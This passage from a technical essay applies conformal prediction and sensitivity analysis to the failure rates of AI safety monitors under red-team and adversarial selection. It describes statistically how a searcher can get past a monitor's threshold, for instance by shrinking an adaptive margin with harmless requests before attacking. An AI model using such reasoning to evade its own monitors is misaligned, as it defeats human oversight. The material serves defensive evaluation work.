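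A model that samples its inputs by a known rule makes the problem easier. The chance of each outcome given its input cancels out, and the order of the initial random cases doesn't matter. The calculation still has about 5 quadrillion terms with 32 initial cases and ten rounds, so Prinster and colleagues use only the selection probabilities from the most recent rounds. Keeping three rounds leaves about 69,000 terms, but the result is approximate and loses the exact guarantee.

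In simulated protein design, corrections using the last three or four rounds kept coverage at the target through all ten rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction fell below it. Some intervals were infinite. In another test, where the inputs with the least certain predictions were selected for labeling, the three-round correction kept its coverage through 70 rounds.

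### Limiting the shift instead of correcting for it

These methods accept whatever the model chooses and adjust the prediction set. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead adjust how far the model may change. A policy gives each possible action, such as a reply, a probability. The developer has an old policy P with an acceptable failure rate and a new policy Q that should perform better but is untested. For a bound β, an intermediate policy gives each action a probability proportional to

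min(Q, β × P).

A very small β gives the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. Suppose three kinds of reply fail 1%, 10% and 50% of the time. They make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the old policy's replies and 10%, 30% and 60% of the new policy's, as in the running example.

| β | Replies that fail 1% of the time | 10% of the time | 50% of the time | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
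| 0.11 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 5.3% |
| 1.8 | 36% | 58% | 6% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 12.4% |
| 60 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 33.1% |

The developer starts with the smallest β and reweights the failures recorded under the old policy to estimate the intermediate policy's failure rate. As in conformal risk control, the estimate also counts the unseen case, giving it the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. The developer raises β until the estimate would exceed the chosen limit α. With 1,000 recorded replies and a limit of 10%, the search stops at a β of about 1.8. In use, the system draws candidate replies and rejects some at random so that the accepted replies follow the intermediate policy.

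Choosing the boldest policy that appears safe tends to favour one whose risk the data happen to understate. The paper proves that the expected loss is nevertheless at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε bounds the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. With α at 10%, B at 1 and ε at 2%, the limit is 11.8%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The old policy must also really meet the limit, and the requests must keep coming from the same distribution.

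Policy control held up in three sets of experiments:

- In active learning on three data sets, it kept the share of forbidden choices at its 20% limit while prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended up lower than without control.
- A 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals came to break the rules. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.
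- In a search for the maximum of a two-dimensional function, violations stayed well below a 40% limit, which a standard method exceeded at all three settings tried.

A fourth experiment filtered false claims out of medical answers, but it tested a companion method for exchangeable data. In the policy-control experiments, a failure was a wasted trial, and the limits on failures were far higher than a developer would accept for serious harm. These experiments are encouraging evidence for the method, but weak evidence that it could hold harmful replies to 1%.

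### A searcher who follows no known rule

All these corrections require knowing what would have been selected if the data had been different. An operator can find this out by rerunning a program or evaluating a sampling rule, and even the deletion requesters who ranked photographs again after each update followed a formula. But nobody can rerun a person who reads the threshold and looks for a way past it, because that person can't forget what they learned and start again with other data. Policy control doesn't solve this either, because it limits changes in the developer's model, and this person changes the requests.

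The original guarantee offers little protection against someone searching for failures. In the opening section's example, where the margin was 12 points, a searcher who finds one request that reliably produces a reply above its limit can send that request every time.

One response is to bound the worst case over a limited set of choices. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) describes guarantees that hold for every covariate shift in a class, like those discussed under weighted conformal prediction. But for each shift, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so a searcher who has seen the calibration set can pick the group whose threshold happened to come out too low.

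To allow for that, the operator needs bounds that hold for every group at once. In the running example, a 98.3% upper confidence bound for each of the three groups gives at least 95% confidence in all three together. The highest bound is about 83%, for attack-like requests, with 5 failures in 10. So even if the searcher reads the whole table and picks any mix of groups, the operator can be at least 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 83%. This limit holds only if the requests within each group are random draws, so a searcher who also chooses the wording can exceed it.

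Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a method of this kind in 2021, and a simple version works directly on the margin. Suppose the operator raises the margin by 9.5 points whenever a reply turns out to exceed its limit and lowers it by 0.5 points after every other reply. The monitor can't underrate a reply by more than 100 points, so the margin can never pass 109.5. Starting from 12, it can rise by at most 97.5 points overall. With m misses in T replies,

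9.5m − 0.5(T − m) ≤ 97.5, so m ≤ 0.05T + 9.75.

At most 59 of any 1,000 replies can therefore exceed their limits, no matter how someone chooses the requests. But the guarantee requires the operator to learn the true grade of every reply afterwards, and it covers only the long-run average. A searcher can send harmless requests until the margin has shrunk and then attack, so every reply that mattered may be among the 59 misses.

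### Calibrating afresh on what the searcher found

The operator can also label the prompts that a searcher found and use a random held-out part to set a new threshold. The guarantee then covers other prompts from the same collection, but not the ones the searcher will find after the threshold changes.

The rank argument still works if each trial is a whole campaign instead of a single prompt. Suppose 19 testers, recruited in the same way, each spend a day looking for the reply whose risk the monitor underestimates most. They work separately and can adapt to the model as much as they like. The operator then sets the margin at the largest error any of them found. A twentieth tester from the same pool, with the same task and time limit, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of finding a larger error.

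This guarantee requires the twentieth tester to work without using the new margin or the earlier testers' discoveries. Each tester also has to look for the largest error, not just one above the current margin. Otherwise a tester might stop at a 13-point error when the margin is 12 but keep searching when the margin is 40, and the campaigns would no longer be exchangeable. Reducing the chance to 1% would take 99 campaigns, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover a more skilled tester or one who searched for a week.

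## When cases are selected for reasons nobody recorded

Reviewers can make a correction fail if they select cases using information about the requests that the company didn't record, even if they don't react to the model or the calibration data.

Suppose the reviewers in the running example first tried their attack-like requests on another company's model and kept mainly the ones that worked. On this company's model, the attack-like requests they kept fail 90% of the time instead of 50%. Nothing else changes, so the reviewers' requests are still 10% ordinary, 30% sensitive and 60% attack-like. The failure rate on them is

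0.10 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.60 × 90% = 57.1%.

Importance weighting and post-stratification still report 33.1%, because both take the attack-like failure rate from the company's random log.

Weighted conformal prediction also fails. Suppose the calibration set is large, the monitor makes its biggest errors on successful attacks, and the company wants prediction sets that miss 10% of true grades. The weights imply that successful attacks make up 30% of the target, so the threshold is set where a third of those attacks have errors above it. Successful attacks actually make up 54% of the target, so the prediction sets miss a third of 54%, or 18%, of true grades, and coverage is 82% instead of 90%.

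### Why the recorded data look fine

The company has a labelled random log and knows which group each request the reviewers picked belongs to. These data are identical whether the reviewers' attacks fail 50% or 90% of the time, so any check based on them must give the same result. In both cases, the weights average 1, the effective sample size is 27, and the weighted group shares match the target exactly.

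Recording one more feature would have fixed the earlier example of non-English requests, but testers may choose requests based on their experience with another model, which the text of a request may not show. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects*, discuss the same problem in medicine, where doctors may give a drug mainly to patients in critical condition without recording that condition. They note that observational data cannot be used to test whether the recorded features include everything relevant to the choice.

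Even people who try to repeat a selection process may not reproduce it. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Error rates rose by 50% to 100% on the new sets. One plausible explanation is that the written procedures left out something that affected which images the original makers kept.

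### Meng's identity

How strong does a hidden reason have to be to cause an error this large? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the gap between a selected sample and the population it came from:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that was selected, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being selected and the outcome.

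To prove the formula, let R be 1 for a selected case and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the outcome. The sample average is E[RY]/E[R], where E averages over the whole population and E[R] = f. Subtracting E[Y] leaves Cov(R, Y)/f. The covariance is ρ times the standard deviations of R and Y, which are √(f(1−f)) and σ, and dividing by f gives the formula. It holds however the sample was chosen, provided the recorded outcomes are correct.

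Suppose the company's full log contains 10,000 attack-like requests, half of which fail, and the reviewers pick 600, of which 540 fail. Then f is 6%, σ is 0.5 and the gap is 40 percentage points, so ρ is about 0.20. If the log were 100 times as large, with the same failure rate, and the reviewers picked the same sample, ρ would be only about 0.02. So a correlation that most researchers would dismiss as negligible can move the observed failure rate from 50% to 90%.

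Random sampling avoids this because it keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N for a population of size N. Because ρ shrinks as the population grows, a random sample of 1,000 works about as well for a country as for a town. Meng compares this to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if the soup is well stirred. When people select themselves, ρ need not shrink as the population grows.

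Meng estimated from a large online survey that ρ was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible US voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as answers from 400 chosen at random. The usual formula would give a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points, but a realistic margin would be about 5 points. Collecting more data in the same way makes the false confidence worse. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies the identity to the 2024 election, shows that if f and ρ stay fixed in a close race, the error measured in nominal standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

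Weights help only if they reduce the correlation. In Meng's version of the identity for weighted samples, uneven weights also increase the middle term, so the correlation has to fall enough to offset that increase. Giving every attack-like request the same weight doesn't change the correlation within that group.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the selected sample's outcomes alone, because R is 1 for every case in it. Researchers need the population's true average from another source, such as an election result.

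### Surveys that missed by 17 points

Official vaccination records were such a source in 2021. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on how many US adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
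|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The Facebook survey's estimate in April was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. With roughly 250 million US adults, the identity implies that the survey's correlation in May was only about 0.01. The smallest survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Even if the CDC figures were off by 5%, as Bradley and colleagues allow, the Facebook survey would still be at least 14 points too high.

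Both large surveys weighted their responses. Facebook's weights corrected for age, gender and state but not for education or race, which explains some of the survey's error. The Census survey did weight on education and race, but still overestimated uptake by more than ten points. Political partisanship, which neither survey recorded, and living in a rural area may also have contributed.

Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, to separate the effect of weighting from that of recruitment. This raised the survey's error by one point. It then overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period, so most of the difference came from who took part. Axios–Ipsos drew on a panel recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, and the panel's organisers gave tablets and internet access to members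 who had none.

The large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A company that tracks failures only in the conversations users report could make the same mistake, since a trend in reported failures may partly reflect changes in who reports them. Small samples aren't automatically better. Of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two missed the CDC figure.

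### Bounding what selection could have done

An analyst who can't measure the effect of a hidden reason can still calculate how much damage a reason of a given strength could do. Let Γ (gamma) be the most that selection can multiply or divide the odds of failure within a group. For the attack-like requests the failure rate in the log is 50%, so the odds are 1. With Γ = 2, the odds among the requests the reviewers picked lie between 1/2 and 2, which means a failure rate between 33.3% and 66.7%. If selection within the other two groups is random, the overall estimates are:

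| Γ | Failure rate on attack-like picks | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 33.3% to 66.7% | 23.1% to 43.1% |
| 5 | 16.7% to 83.3% | 13.1% to 53.1% |
| 9 | 10% to 90% | 9.1% to 57.1% |

By Bayes' rule, Γ also limits how much more likely the reviewers were to pick a request that fails than one that doesn't, or the reverse. A rate of 90% means they were nine times as likely to pick an attack that works as one that doesn't, so only the last row's range includes the true rate of 57.1%. Applying Γ = 2 to all three groups would widen the range only slightly, to between 21.6% and 45.7%, because attack-like requests account for most of the estimate.

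These ranges leave out the sampling error in the 50%, which comes from only ten requests. The 95% interval for attack-like failures is about 19% to 81%. Using that interval instead of 50%, with Γ = 2, gives an overall range of 9% to 57%. Collecting more calibration cases would shrink the part of this range due to sampling error, but not the part due to Γ.

The data don't determine Γ, so someone has to judge what value is plausible. It often helps to work backwards from a decision. If the company would delay a release when the failure rate on the reviewers' requests exceeds 50%, the attack-like rate would have to exceed 78%, which requires a Γ of about 3.6. The reviewers could easily have been 3.6 times as likely to pick an attack that works if they tested their prompts beforehand.

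This kind of argument goes back to a debate about smoking. Sceptics suggested that some unmeasured factor, such as a hormone, might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated how closely such a factor would have to be associated with smoking, and concluded that no factor that strong could reasonably exist. It is harder to rule out strong selection by a red team, because we would expect a red team to prefer attacks that work.

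### Prediction sets that allow for a hidden reason

Jin and colleagues built the same idea into weighted conformal prediction. In their main model, Γ limits how much selection can multiply or divide each outcome's probability within a group, rather than its odds, so the same Γ allows wider ranges. At Γ = 2, the attack-like failure rate can range from 25% to 75%, and the overall rate from 18.1% to 48.1%. The hidden reason in the example, which raises the attack-like failure rate to 90%, needs a Γ of 5 on the probability scale and 9 on the odds scale, so Γ values from the two scales should not be compared directly.

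Each case then has a range of possible weights. If only the attack-like requests are in doubt and Γ is 2, an attack-like request that had a weight of 60 can have any weight from 30 to 120. The method looks for a threshold that works for all of them:

1. Pick a candidate threshold.
2. Give every calibration case with a score at or below it the smallest weight in its range.
3. Give the other calibration cases, and the new case, the largest weight in theirs.
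4. Use the lowest candidate at which the cases from step 2 still hold at least 1−α of the total weight.

If the true weights lie within their ranges, coverage is at least 1−α. If some fall outside, the guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how often and how far they do. *Conformal Sensitivity Analysis for Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) presents an equivalent procedure, developed independently.

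In the running example, the company has too little data for this protection. A new attack-like request now accounts for 120 of the total weight of 820, or 14.6%, so its threshold is infinite even at α = 0.10. A finite threshold at α = 0.05 would require about 3,300 random requests, compared with 1,140 when the weights are known.

Jin and colleagues tested the method in simulations where a hidden variable caused all the variation in outcomes that the recorded features didn't explain, and where selection depended on that variable in nearly the worst possible way. With Γ as high as 5, coverage stayed at or above the target for every sample size, while sets built without accounting for the hidden variable fell below it. Coverage was often close to the target, so the sets weren't much wider than necessary. But the researchers gave the method the correct Γ, which a company wouldn't know.

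The same calculation can show how fragile a conclusion is. Jin and colleagues analysed data on whether a programme to change students' attitudes to learning improved their results. For 7.2% of the students, the evidence of a benefit at the 90% level would still hold if there were a hidden reason with Γ = 2, and for a few it would hold even with Γ = 5. An operator could similarly calculate how large Γ must be before the upper limit on a reply's harm crosses the level at which the operator would block the reply.

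### Protection against any shift within a distance

Cauchois and colleagues make no assumption about what causes the shift. They construct prediction sets that are valid for every target distribution within a chosen distance of the source. The worst-case threshold is an ordinary conformal threshold at a stricter level, and that level depends only on the target coverage, the chosen distance and the measure of distance used.

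The rule is simplest for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025), which applies the method to monitoring autonomous systems, states that coverage can fall by at most the distance ε. An operator who wants 90% coverage and allows for an ε of 5 percentage points therefore calibrates at 95%, apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set. If ε is 10 points or more, the threshold is infinite.

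This is a poor way to handle a large change that the company already knows about. In the running example, the different group shares alone put the source and target 80 points apart. It makes more sense to correct for the shares with weights and use the distance only for the shift that remains. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) refines the approach by separating changes in the inputs from changes in the outcomes given the inputs, which makes the prediction sets smaller. In the example, the hidden reason still leaves a distance of 24 points after weighting, because successful attacks make up 54% of the target instead of 30%. No finite threshold can guarantee 90% coverage against every shift of that size.

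Cauchois and colleagues suggest choosing the distance by searching the calibration data for regions of inputs where the nonconformity scores are high, then allowing for a shift large enough to cover those regions. They describe this as a heuristic. It could reveal that attack-like requests are harder than the rest, but it won't reliably find a reason for selection that isn't reflected in the recorded inputs.

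### A bound for data that are not exchangeable

The bound with a penalty for mismatch, which appeared in the discussion of deleted data, comes from a 2023 paper by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues. The penalty it subtracts from coverage is Σ ω̃ᵢ dᵢ, where each dᵢ is the total variation distance that results from swapping case i with the new case. The analyst has to fix the weights in advance. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the bound to losses between A and B. If the loss never rises as the system becomes more cautious, then

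expected loss ≤ α + (B − A) × Σ ω̃ᵢ dᵢ.

Suppose the company calibrates on a large random sample of attack-like requests, weighting them equally, and then applies the threshold to the attack-like requests the reviewers chose. If the reviewers chose based only on whether an attack works, every dᵢ is 0.4. Guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 50%, though actual coverage would be 82% if successful attacks again have the highest scores. A 5% limit on a loss between 0 and 1 would rise to 45%.

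Farinhas and colleagues say that the distances are usually unknown. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two individual cases, which is easier to estimate. Using this bound here doubles the penalty to 0.8 and leaves a coverage guarantee of only 10%.

Choosing better weights can reduce the penalty. Farinhas and colleagues give more weight to recent cases when data drift over time, and to similar questions in question answering. This works if the analyst knows which calibration cases most resemble the new one. When the reason for selection is hidden, the company can't tell which attack-like requests in its log are the kind the reviewers would have picked. It can't reduce every weight either, because the new case's weight would then dominate and the threshold would become infinite.

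The bound shows that a slight departure from exchangeability lowers coverage only slightly, but someone who can't measure the distances can't use it to tell whether the departure is slight. Like Γ, it is most useful for working backward from a desired guarantee to the assumption that guarantee requires. To promise 85% coverage from a 90% threshold, the company would have to believe that the average distance is at most 0.05. In this example, that means believing that the reviewers' attacks fail between 45% and 55% of the time, which is close to assuming the answer.

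### Labelling some of the selected cases

If the selected cases already exist, the company can avoid these assumptions by drawing a random sample of them and checking the replies. The random draw makes the labelled cases representative of everything the reviewers picked, whatever their reasons. With 25 labels and a true failure rate of 33.1%, the standard error is 9.4 percentage points, about the same as the 9.5 points from post-stratifying all 1,000 calibration cases. If the true rate is 57.1%, the standard error is 9.9 points, but the estimate is now centred on the true rate.

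The new labels can also be used to test the reweighted estimate of 33.1%. If the true rate is 57.1%, a 95% interval will exclude that estimate about 60% of the time with 25 labels and more than 90% of the time with 50. Labelled cases from the target can also be used to build prediction sets. Nineteen are enough for a finite threshold at α = 0.05, and the usual rank argument then applies to the rest of the reviewers' collection.

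The 25 requests have to be drawn at random, and every reply has to be labeled. If the reviewers choose which requests to send, they introduce another selection. If graders can't agree on 5 of the 25 replies, leaving those out could also bias the estimate. With 11 failures among the other 20, the failure rate in the full sample could be from 44% to 64%, depending on how many of the five are failures.

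Williams and colleagues had the same advantage when they checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against real conversations, because they did not have to assume that the new conversations resembled the old ones.

A company can't sample cases that don't exist yet, such as next month's attacks or the requests of people who have yet to ask for deletion. Some outcomes are also too dangerous or too slow to check, such as whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work.

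Labels from earlier selections may still help with later ones. About 15 of the 25 sampled requests would be attack-like. If 13 or 14 of those caused failures, the company would have evidence that these reviewers strongly favour attacks that work, and could choose a larger Γ for their next collection. Meng similarly proposed using the correlations measured after the 2016 election as a starting point for the 2020 polls. This relies on the selection process staying much the same, which is a reasonable hope for a standing panel of reviewers but much less so for attackers who learn from each attempt.

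Small samples provide little information about hazards that haven't occurred. If none of 25 sampled cases fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 11%. A company could instead apply Γ to the upper bound from its calibration set. With no failures in 1,000 random cases, that bound is 0.3%, and Γ = 9 raises it to 2.6%. But this calculation needs a limit on how strongly selection can favour failures, and an attacker who can keep searching until something works may exceed any limit the company chose in advance.
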